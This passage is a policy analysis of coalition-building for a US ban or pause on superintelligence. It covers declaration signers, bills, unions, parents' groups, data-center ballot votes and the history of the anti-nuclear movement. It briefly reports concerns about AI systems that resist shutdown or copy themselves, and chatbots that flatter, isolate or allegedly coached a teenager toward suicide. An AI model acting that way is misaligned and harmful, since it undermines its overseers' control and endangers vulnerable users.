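About 90 people met in New Orleans in January 2026, at the institute's invitation, to work on a common position. Their work led to a longer declaration in March. It calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, for limits on concentrated power, and for companies to be legally liable for harm. It repeats the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds mandatory off switches. It also opposes systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown.

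*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organizations, ranging from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage, to Progressive Democrats of America. Unions, parents' groups, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute itself also signed. But the list leans left. By a rough count, four of the 42 have a mainly conservative or religious following: the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Blessed Mother Family Foundation and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive, Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist. At least a dozen belong to the labor movement or the progressive left, including the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and UltraViolet. Most of the others work on technology policy and have no obvious party affiliation. The list includes no gun owners' association,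 farm federation or large evangelical denomination, the kinds of groups whose calls a Republican senator would notice.

The Sanders bill was an early test of how far the signers' agreement went. Steinhauser's organization signed the declaration, which asks for a prohibition on superintelligence. Six months later Sanders and Casar proposed the first bill that attempted one, and Steinhauser, the best-connected Republican among the signers, declined to endorse it. He may have objected to the pause, the new department or the prison terms rather than to the ban.

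Roll Call reported that Sanders spoke on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation. He introduced his bill eight days later. The assembly shares its name with the declaration, but it is unclear who paid for the event.

The connections between left and right depend largely on one organization, the institute that convened both texts. The Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America would not ordinarily meet. If the convening institute cut its spending after a win, both groups could go on lobbying, but they would lose the occasion to agree on which threshold or draft rule to defend. Before a win, the signers could reduce that risk with little effort by choosing a few people from each side to speak for all of them during rulemaking.

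### Legislators behind the ban and behind milder bills

The bill's known sponsors are Sanders (who votes with the Democrats), Casar (who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus), and Ansari. The bill is unusual even on the left. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). When the sponsors introduced the bill, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that they wanted it to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates.

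A month earlier, likely 2028 contenders had been reluctant to back Sanders's call for a pause. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff would not comment, although Ocasio-Cortez leads a House bill to halt data center construction. Rep. Ro Khanna supported a halt on data centers in three states. Sen. Chris Murphy's office pointed to an essay in which he had criticized the industry's values. These are some of the party's strongest critics of AI companies, and if they would not commit to a pause in August, less critical Democrats probably would not have either. Coxon's resignation and the midterms came afterward, so some of them may have changed their positions.

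Proposals with sponsors from both parties fall short of a pause. In 2023, Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of the most capable models. In September 2025 they introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program and bar them from deploying any that had not complied, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Companies could keep training while the government tested, but the government could keep a system off the market.

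By December 2026 some Republicans had joined Democrats in introducing proposals to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press, which did not name them. Phil Aroneanu, who directs Irreplaceable, expects more to follow. He told the AP that the position of those who would let AI development "rip" will collapse quickly once it starts to weaken. He is promoting a campaign, though, and no Republican leader in Congress had adopted his demand.

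The largest bipartisan vote on AI so far came in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans had put the moratorium in the bill and tied it to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did many state legislators and attorneys general from both parties, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025).

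The vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates how much the parties agreed. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and Sen. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once he had lost. Some senators wanted to protect children or musicians, while others objected to Washington overruling their states. A federal pause would satisfy the first group but not necessarily the second. The agreement also did not last long, since the draft Great American AI Act, which has support from both parties, would again override some state laws. The vote is still good evidence that the industry can lose badly in a Republican Senate when governors, parents and artists all complain at once. Defenders of a pause would want to recreate that opposition if a hostile clause appeared in a spending bill.

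### Trump and the populist right

Trump has moved from favoring light regulation to dismissing the danger. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH.

Republican voters have not fully followed Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16 with a margin of error of 4 points, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of his job performance. Only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. In AI, 73 percent of Republicans prioritized safety and 18 percent prioritized innovation, but only 28 percent thought Trump put safety first. Trump and his critics on the right could still win over the 42 percent who were unsure,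 and Trump has the larger audience.

Those critics object mainly to the power of technology companies and to AI's effects on workers, children and communities. Gov. Ron DeSantis of Florida said in January that he did not want Floridians to "end up road kill with this AI revolution", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He has supported privacy rules, limits on AI in mental health care and insurance decisions, and controls on data centers. Hawley told a conference of national conservatives in September 2025 that the ambitions of AI's developers were incompatible with American ideals and the dignity of work. Bannon goes furthest by signing the call for a prohibition.

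Little of this would help the Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of DeSantis's measures addresses the training of frontier models. Many conservatives who distrust AI companies also distrust new federal agencies, and they would expect a Democratic president to choose some of the secretaries. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids creating a new agency by using the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have long experience with secret and dangerous technology. A pause run by that department might be easier for a Republican to defend, but an energy secretary who disliked it could weaken it just as easily.

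### The case against waiting for both parties

Some supporters of a pause would answer that looking for Republican votes will produce a weak law or no law. The record since 2023 strongly supports this view. The framework that Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, agreed on did not become law in three years. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework the White House issued in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. A law along those lines could pass with large majorities without restricting the development of frontier models.

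Before January 2029, advocates have little choice but to seek Republican support. If the Democratic caucus had 52 senators and all of them supported a pause, it would need 8 Republicans to end a filibuster, the procedure by which 41 senators can block a vote. To override a veto from Trump, it would need 15 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. Democrats may have a president in 2029 and could then change the Senate's rules so that 51 votes are enough. But that would also remove the main obstacle to outright repeal, because a later Republican majority would need only 51 votes too.

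Laws that one party passes alone can still last. Democrats enacted the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without one Republican vote. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, but their attempt to repeal it failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. By then millions of people stood to lose insurance, and many said so at town hall meetings. Several Republican governors had also accepted the law's money to expand Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Later that year Congress used the tax bill to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, which disabled one of the law's main parts. A pause has no comparable group of beneficiaries, and its opponents would try to weaken its threshold or rules directly, as Congress did with the penalty.

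Votes from both parties also don't guarantee that a law will last. The No Child Left Behind Act, which set testing requirements for schools, passed the Senate by 87 to 10 in 2001. Teachers, parents and states came to dislike it, and in 2015 Congress replaced it with a law that returned much of the power to the states, again with large majorities from both parties. The law's support at enactment mattered less than whether people still liked it once it was in operation.

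A few well-placed Republican legislators may therefore help more than a large number of Republican votes on the day a pause passes. A Republican on the appropriations committee could keep a spending bill from including a clause that blocks enforcement. One on the commerce committee could question a secretary who had written minimal rules. Advocates could start looking for these legislators while the law was still being negotiated and accept some of their terms, such as using the Energy Department, without giving up the halt on training.

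A treaty might attract more conservatives than a statute would. Nearly half of Trump's voters in the Politico poll thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks, according to IRTAFAX. A domestic pause conflicts with that view, but an agreement that also bound China would partly satisfy it. Steinhauser, who would not endorse the Sanders bill, called in September for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president. That month Khanna also called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, Roll Call reported. A treaty would also need votes from both parties, because the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds majority.

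## Unions, artists, parents and opponents of data centers

A teachers' union or a group of bereaved parents is harder for a senator to ignore than PauseAI. Pause groups already have links with some of these partners. SAG-AFTRA, the union of US film and television actors, and the American Federation of Teachers both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside PauseAI in March 2026. Most of the partners existed before anyone campaigned for a pause and would still have work to do after one became law.

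How much a partner would help depends first on whether a pause on training above 10²⁵ operations would give the partner what it wants. It also depends on whether AI companies could satisfy the partner with a separate concession, and whether the partner has its own members and income.

### What a pause would leave in place

Most of the harms that partners complain about come from models already on sale, which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not restrict. Teenagers could still confide in chatbots, and employers could still use them to replace call-center staff.

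The threshold would also miss many of the programs that artists object to. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, took about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. Each chip can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision, so the whole run took at most:

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

The pause would begin at almost 60 times the computation used to train Stable Diffusion, so anyone could legally train a similar new program during the pause. Programs that imitate a voice generally need even less computation.

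### Unions whose members fear replacement

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, has more than 60 member unions representing nearly 15 million workers. In its principles on AI, published in October 2025, the federation calls for bargaining rights over new technology, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. The principles do not include a halt to training. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's center for technology policy, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but the federation itself did not.

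A pause would help these workers by delaying systems that could do more of their jobs, but it would not affect the systems their employers use now. Laws on how employers use AI would help more directly. In 2025, California's legislature passed such a bill, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. If Congress offered a national version in return for weaker rules on frontier models, many union leaders would probably accept.

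The American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members, wants teachers to decide how schools use AI and wants protection for students. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, paid for by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The funding comes to $4.6 million a year for five years, or about $2.56 per member each year, so the union could afford to lose it. The funding gives the union a working relationship with companies that a pause would restrict, but the union still signed the declaration eight months later.

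The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) represents about 2 million workers in health care, building services and government. It did not sign the declaration, but in June 2026 it joined more than 130 groups in asking congressional leaders to reject the Great American AI Act. According to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), the groups warned that the act would freeze state AI laws for three years. Pause groups also want to stop that freeze, but they would no longer share this goal with SEIU if Congress dropped it.

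The Teamsters have about 1.3 million members, many of them drivers, and want a human operator in every heavy self-driving truck. California's legislature voted for that requirement in 2023 and 2024, and Newsom vetoed it both times. A training pause would probably do little for drivers, since companies can improve driving software without a frontier language model. The Teamsters did not sign the declaration. They have better relations with Republicans than most unions do, and their president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the party's 2024 convention. That could make them useful in a fight over a spending bill, but they have the weakest reason of these unions to join it.

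All these unions get most of their money from dues, which do not depend on public alarm about AI. One dollar a year from each worker in the AFL-CIO's unions would raise nearly $15 million, more than four times PauseAI's most ambitious budget. But union leaders must win elections, and members who pay dues to get better wages may object to a long campaign over a computing threshold. The unions' independence would protect them from the pause groups' donors, but it would also prevent pause groups from directing them.

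### The building trades

Construction unions gain from the AI boom because electricians, pipefitters and laborers build the data centers that AI companies need. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 unions, has more than three million members in the United States and Canada. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that unions view data centers more favorably than the public does because of the construction jobs.

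A pause would reduce demand for new data centers, though it is hard to tell by how much. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on running its models for customers. Serving customers has probably taken a growing share of computing spending since then, and companies would still need data centers for it during a pause.

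A construction union has left an alliance over jobs before. In January 2012 the Laborers' International Union quit the BlueGreen Alliance, a partnership of unions and environmental groups, because other groups in the alliance opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which the union's workers hoped to build. Most of the building unions belong to the AFL-CIO, so they could press the federation to stay out of a campaign for a pause. That may be one reason only the federation's Tech Institute signed the declaration.

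Pause groups could try to keep the building trades neutral by leaving data centers out of a pause law. But Sanders also wants to halt data center construction, and local opponents of data centers would want the campaign to support him, so the campaign cannot fully satisfy both them and the building trades.

### Actors and writers

Actors and screenwriters have won more from employers on AI than almost any other workers. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118 days, partly over AI. Under the writers' contract that followed, studios could not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or require a writer to use AI, and they had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. The guild reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful.

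SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract required studios to get a performer's consent to make or use a digital replica, a computer copy of the performer's voice or body. If a studio made the replica while employing the performer, it had to pay for the days the performer would otherwise have worked. The contract had weaker rules on synthetic performers, which are characters that AI generates without copying any one person. Studios had to notify the union and bargain with it over these characters.

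SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract tightened the rules on synthetic performers. Studios stated that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios* (2026). They also agreed not to replace striking performers with digital replicas, and to have a business reason they can explain before scanning anyone. The parties did not define that phrase, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes, so the union will have to argue about its meaning film by film. Unlike most pause groups, the union has paid staff whose job is to enforce contracts.

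A pause on training would do little to meet the unions' remaining demands. Studios could still make replicas with existing software, and no threshold near 10²⁵ operations would require consent or payment. AI companies can meet these demands separately. In October 2025 SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI and the actor Bryan Cranston issued a joint statement after users of OpenAI's video generator Sora made unauthorized clips of him. OpenAI promised stronger protection for people's voices and likenesses, and it supports the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of themselves. Writers can also win payment through the courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

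SAG-AFTRA has nonetheless supported limits on frontier models. In 2024 it urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, so AI safety groups and an actors' union have already supported the same bill. Newsom vetoed it. The Writers Guild has a weaker link to the pause campaign and did not sign the declaration.

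The unions' contracts may lower their members' interest in AI. In the vote on the 2023 actors' contract, 38 percent of eligible members took part, and 78 percent of voters approved it. In the June 2026 vote, turnout was 19.25 percent, and 91.42 percent of voters approved. Turnout probably fell partly because the 2023 deal followed a strike and the 2026 deal followed calm negotiations, but the drop still suggests that many members stop paying attention once the union seems to be handling the issue.

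Both unions' new contracts last four years instead of the usual three. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed the extra year for stability, and the union agreed after they made it worthwhile. Writers approved their contract on April 24, according to Associated Press' *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). The next full negotiations should therefore come in 2030. If Congress enacted a pause in 2029, actors and writers would be preparing new AI demands just as the department wrote its first rules. The unions would have reason to follow the rulemaking, but they would need their staff for the negotiations.

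SAG-AFTRA charges each member fixed dues plus a percentage of their earnings under union contracts, and the writers' guilds do much the same. This income does not come from AI donors, but it would fall if studios used AI to make films with fewer people. A pause might slow that loss by delaying better video models, at least those large enough to exceed the pause's threshold.

### Parents who have lost children

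Some of the strongest advocates for chatbot rules are parents whose children died. Parents RISE! is a group of parents who blame social media for their children's deaths or injuries. David's Legacy Foundation began in Texas after David Molak, a 16-year-old who had been bullied online by classmates, killed himself in 2016. Both groups signed the declaration with PauseAI. They want companies to design safe products and to face lawsuits when they do not.

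Parents in Florida have asked for similar things. Jennifer Mitchell, whose son died after what she describes as harmful influence from social media, went to the state capital in spring 2026 to support an AI Bill of Rights that would protect children, privacy and people's names and likenesses. Governor Ron DeSantis backed it and the state Senate passed it, but the House speaker refused to take it up because he thought Congress should act, according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. None of these protections depends on how much computation a company used to train its model.

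ParentsTogether has a larger following, about three million parents by its own count, though many may only read its emails. In 2025 its advocacy arm and the Heat Initiative, another child-safety group, used accounts registered to children to test Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation. The Heat Initiative signed the declaration, but ParentsTogether did not. A ban on companion chatbots for minors, which Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in the GUARD Act of October 2025, would meet much of ParentsTogether's demand.

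Bereaved parents may be the partners least likely to lose interest after a win. David's Legacy Foundation won its first goal in 2017, when Texas passed a cyberbullying law named after Maurine Molak's son David. Molak then joined the campaign for the federal Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed 91 to 3 in 2024 but the House did not pass. The foundation was still active nine years after its first win, but it had moved on to another law about children and would probably do the same after a pause.

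These groups have little money. Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation rely on donations and a few people willing to describe the worst event of their lives to legislators. They could provide witnesses for a hearing on a weak rule, but not engineers who could explain its weaknesses.

### OpenAI's agreement with Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media, a San Francisco nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, settled with OpenAI within a few months of starting a campaign against it. In 2025 the group wrote a California bill to restrict chatbots for children. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, the group proposed a ballot measure with similar terms. In December OpenAI filed a rival measure that mostly repeated an existing state chatbot law. Critics called OpenAI's measure a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates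 join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media replaced their separate measures with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would make companies estimate users' ages, submit to independent child-safety audits and report the risks to the attorney general. It would also ban advertising aimed at children, and stop chatbots from simulating romance with them or encouraging them to withdraw from family and friends. Common Sense dropped its demands to ban students' phones in schools and to ban minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. OpenAI was to give the campaign at least $10 million, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

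CalMatters put the number of signatures needed at 546,651, and The News International put it at about 875,000. The higher figure is probably right, because the measure would have amended California's constitution, which requires more signatures than proposing an ordinary law. The deadline was June 25. It is unclear whether the campaign met it or what happened to the measure afterward.

The legislature acted on many of the same concerns. On September 10, Newsom signed Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The law requires companies to verify ages, offer parental controls, provide crisis support and limit advertising that targets children (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). It also makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against outputs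 such as sexual material, romantic role-play and manipulation that isolates users. OpenAI, which had opposed state AI laws a year earlier, took part in the negotiations and supported the final bill.

The outcome is good evidence that a child-safety partner can settle separately, and that an AI company will pay for a settlement. It is weaker evidence about the groups that signed the declaration, because Common Sense did not sign it and had not asked for a pause. Common Sense had also worked with OpenAI since 2024, when they announced a partnership on guidance for teenagers. Parents who distrust the companies might refuse a similar offer. Blaze Media's *Why every conservative parent should be watching California right now* attacked the agreement from the right, arguing that it gave OpenAI moral cover and that small competitors would struggle with the cost of complying.

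A separate settlement can also leave a partner with less than it expected. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to write exemptions for some key products into several states' chatbot safety rules. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from Adam's Law because it does not allow users under 18. Parents who discover such gaps may return to the campaign, though they would probably ask for a stronger chatbot law.

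A pause could make Adam's Law harder to obey. The behaviors the law covers include excessive praise or flattery, which companies usually correct by training the model further. The pause would forbid that for covered systems. A company could still add age checks, parental controls and separate filters, or return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT too flattering. But it could not retrain the model to remove the flattery. Parents would have good reason to object, and companies would be quick to point out the problem. An exemption for safety changes would solve it, but companies might use the exemption to make their models more capable, and the department would have to check what each change did.

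### The November votes on data centers

Opposition to data centers won more votes in 2026 than any other campaign against the AI industry. On November 3, towns and counties in ten states voted on measures about them. An early count reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* found 45 measures, of which 33 restrictive ones had passed and six more were on track to pass. A later count in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) found 41 measures, and voters took the restrictive side in 40. The early count may be higher by four because it included recall votes against Ohio officials who had supported data centers.

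Opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 votes. Voters approved 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 that favored data centers. The 27 included only five complete bans, along with 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. Ohio accounted for 21 of the total, so the campaign was much stronger there than elsewhere. The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

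Voters opposed data centers mainly for local reasons. People in Ohio worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive dealings between officials and developers, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). An organizer in northern Florida heard about utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In a spring survey, half of the opponents told Gallup that data centers use too many resources, and 18 percent each mentioned water and energy. Another 22 percent cited quality of life, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*.

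Fewer people mentioned AI itself. In a September poll by the New York Times and Siena, 32 percent cited water or the environment and 18 percent cited distrust of AI, according to Cawley (2026), *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*. If those are shares of opponents, who make up nearly two-thirds of the public, about 12 percent of adults oppose data centers because they distrust AI. That is still many people for a pause campaign to approach. But Angela Huffman, who leads Farm Action and helped organize opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she does not oppose AI in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Tom's Hardware gave similar reasons for the opposition in an August headline, *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*.

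Local limits and a training pause also measure different things. The commonest limit in Ohio was 25 megawatts of electricity. Suppose a data center of that size uses Nvidia's H100 chips, and each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The building could hold about 18,000 of them. If each did 40 percent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching the pause threshold would take:

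10²⁵ / (18,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.4 million seconds, or about 16 days

A company could therefore train a covered model in a building that the town would allow. A much larger data center that only ran existing models would break the local limit but comply with the pause.

A pause would slow the construction of new data centers, but it would not shut down the ones people already live beside. In Ohio, projects that already had permits will mostly go ahead. The vote could make existing data centers more valuable, because they will face less competition from new ones and may command higher rents, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The companies that already own the most capacity would gain most.

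Developers can offer separate concessions too. After the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and avoiding strain on local power and water. A developer that brought its own power supply and paid for new lines would address complaints about electricity bills, though it might bring more noise and pollution. A town can also win completely if the developer builds in the next county instead, but that does nothing to bring about a pause.

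Still, these campaigners know how to protect a win. Many of the Ohio measures amended city charters, so a later council could not undo them by its own vote. A Kansas measure banned large water-using data centers for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Pause advocates might borrow that approach. Congress cannot bind a later Congress, but it could require its own approval before a secretary raised the computing threshold or ended the pause.

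The Ohio campaigners also kept going after they won. Conserve Ohio, a coalition of lawyers and volunteers that helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures, began helping other communities amend their charters. It is also collecting signatures for a 2027 state constitutional amendment that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts. This happened within days of the vote, so it is too early to know whether interest will last. But the town-by-town victories gave people an obvious next step, which a single national pause might not do.

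The local groups have many volunteers and little money. Data Center Resistance, which opposes the projects, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the vote showed that volunteers can win locally without matching the industry's money. They would not have the same chance in a fight over a federal rule, because the public does not vote on federal rules.

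### Money from AI safety donors and from AI companies

A partner that depended on the same donors as PauseAI would be less independent than it looked, because both might lose their grants at the same time. The clearest case among the 42 organizations on the declaration is PauseAI itself, which had received most of its income from the Future of Life Institute, the declaration's convener. Counting the two as separate supporters would overstate how broad the coalition is.

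It is unclear whether any of the unions or parents' groups has received money from AI safety donors. The institute's tax return for 2025 should list every US organization it gave more than $5,000, and large unions must report their finances to the Department of Labor every year. Comparing these documents with the declaration's list of signers would show how many had a financial tie to its convener. The comparison would miss gifts through donor-advised funds, which can hide the original donor, and help other than grants. For example, the institute's meeting in New Orleans would have helped any group that could not afford to organize one.

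Losing grants would probably matter little to the largest partners. A grant of $500,000 would come to less than 30 cents per member of the teachers' union, but it could be a large part of a small parents' group's budget. If that group attended every hearing because a grant paid for its travel, it would stop attending when the grant ended, however strongly its members felt.

The visible money has come from AI companies instead. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for the teachers' academy, and OpenAI promised millions to its campaign with Common Sense. In 2023 the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft that included training for workers and a chance to advise the company on AI. As far as is known, none of these arrangements bars a partner from supporting a pause. But they give the companies an established way to approach partners privately about a disputed threshold or draft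 rule.

### Whether unmet demands would keep partners in the campaign

A pause would leave many of the partners' demands unmet, so they would have reason to stay active. They would keep their lobbyists, their contacts in Congress and their distrust of AI companies. If companies attacked the pause and state chatbot laws in the same bill, pause advocates could ask for help from partners who were still lobbying.

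But active partners may work on other issues. Suzanne Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986) found that organizations form coalitions when they face an unusual threat or opportunity. When that passes, each organization's need for money and recognition can break up the coalition. A pause would remove the shared threat for some partners, and each would still have its own unfinished work. A union with two technology lobbyists would probably assign them to workplace surveillance before the department's computing threshold.

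Opponents could also use a single bill to separate pause groups from their partners. If Congress proposed to give performers a federal right over digital replicas, ban companion chatbots for minors and raise the training threshold to 10²⁶ operations, SAG-AFTRA and ParentsTogether would each gain something they had sought for years and lose little from the higher threshold. Pause groups would have to ask them to reject the bill. A signature on a declaration would be a weak reason to agree, and partners that never signed wouldn't have that reason.

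The outcome depends mostly on whether partners have a stake in the same decisions as the pause groups. Congress could give them one by requiring rules for chatbots, replicas and automated decisions at work, as well as for frontier models, before the pause could end. Parents and unions would then have to comment on the department's drafts to get what they wanted, and a secretary who ended the pause with minimal rules would disappoint them. But a broader law would have more opponents, and partners might agree to end the pause as soon as their own rules were ready. The building trades still would not join, because they would be waiting for construction to speed up again.

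State laws offer the best common ground without any such bargain. Unions, parents and pause groups all have reason to oppose a federal law that overrides them. But some partners could accept an exception that protected only the laws they care about. A federal law that overrode everything except child-safety laws would satisfy many parents and leave pause groups with fewer allies to defend the laws they want.

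| Partner | What it wants | Would a training pause deliver it? | Separate concession that could satisfy it | Own income and members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute | Bargaining rights over AI and limits on its use at work | Only by delaying more capable systems | A national law on AI in the workplace | Payments from unions with nearly 15 million workers |
| American Federation of Teachers | Teachers' control over AI in schools and protection for students | Very little | School rules and company-funded training | Dues from 1.8 million members, plus a $23 million academy paid for by AI companies |
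| SEIU | State laws that protect workers and the public | Very little | A federal law that leaves state laws alone | Dues from about 2 million members |
| Teamsters | Human operators in heavy self-driving trucks | Probably not | A law requiring operators | Dues from about 1.3 million members |
| Building trades | Construction jobs, including on data centers | No, it could reduce them | Continued construction | Dues from more than three million members |
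| SAG-AFTRA | Consent and pay for replicas, few synthetic performers | No, though it might delay better video models | The 2026 contract and the NO FAKES Act | Dues that rise and fall with members' earnings |
| Writers Guild | Credit, pay and control over the use of scripts | No | Contract terms and payment for training data | Dues that rise and fall with members' earnings |
| Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation | Safe design and liability for harm to children | No | Stronger child-safety and liability laws | Donations and a few very committed parents |
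| ParentsTogether | Protection from harmful chatbots | No | A ban on companion chatbots for minors | About three million parents by its own count, many perhaps only on a mailing list |
| Common Sense Media | Age checks, audits and limits on chatbots for children | No | A chatbot law, or an agreement like the one with OpenAI | Its own budget, but no dues-paying members who govern it |
| Local opponents of data centers | Lower bills, less noise and water use, and a say over projects | In part, by slowing new construction | Developers paying for power, or moving elsewhere | Many volunteers and little money |

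## What happened to the movements against nuclear testing and the arms race

American campaigners against nuclear weapons have called for a halt to testing or the arms race several times since 1957, and have sometimes won part of what they asked for. Their main organization shrank after a 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, and another shrank after the House of Representatives endorsed a freeze on nuclear weapons in 1983. But in 1992, when the peace movement was already small, Congress stopped US underground tests, and that halt lasted for decades.

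### SANE and the 1963 treaty

SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, began in 1957 as a campaign against hydrogen bomb tests, whose radioactive fallout was turning up in wheat and milk. It had about 25,000 members by mid-1958, according to EBSCO, a publisher of library reference works. Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, counts 175 local chapters and estimates they had 4,000 to 7,000 active volunteers. The national office never had more than 12 paid staff or a budget above $760,000 a year in 1984 dollars (about $2.4 million today).

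SANE's co-chair, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963. He also helped write the speech that persuaded Khrushchev to negotiate, according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but not underground.

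Public concern soon collapsed. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) reports that 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 percent did in 1965. The treaty seemed to have reduced the danger, and underground tests gave television nothing to show. Boyer also blames enthusiasm for nuclear power, theories of deterrence that few people outside the field could follow, and the Vietnam War. But Vietnam cannot explain the first losses, because the Student Peace Union drew only 25 delegates to its spring 1964 convention and disbanded, almost a year before the United States escalated the war.

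SANE survived with a few paid staff and a handful of chapters. It took up Vietnam partly to find new members and money, according to EBSCO. In July 1966 its board listed disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons as the ninth item on a long agenda otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. A year later the group split over its ties to the radical wing of the antiwar movement. Cousins and the executive director resigned, and the group's best-known member, the pediatrician Benjamin Spock, soon left too. The treaty was not the only cause of SANE's decline. The group had already lost several directors and its student branch over its response to a senator's 1960 accusation that it harbored communists.

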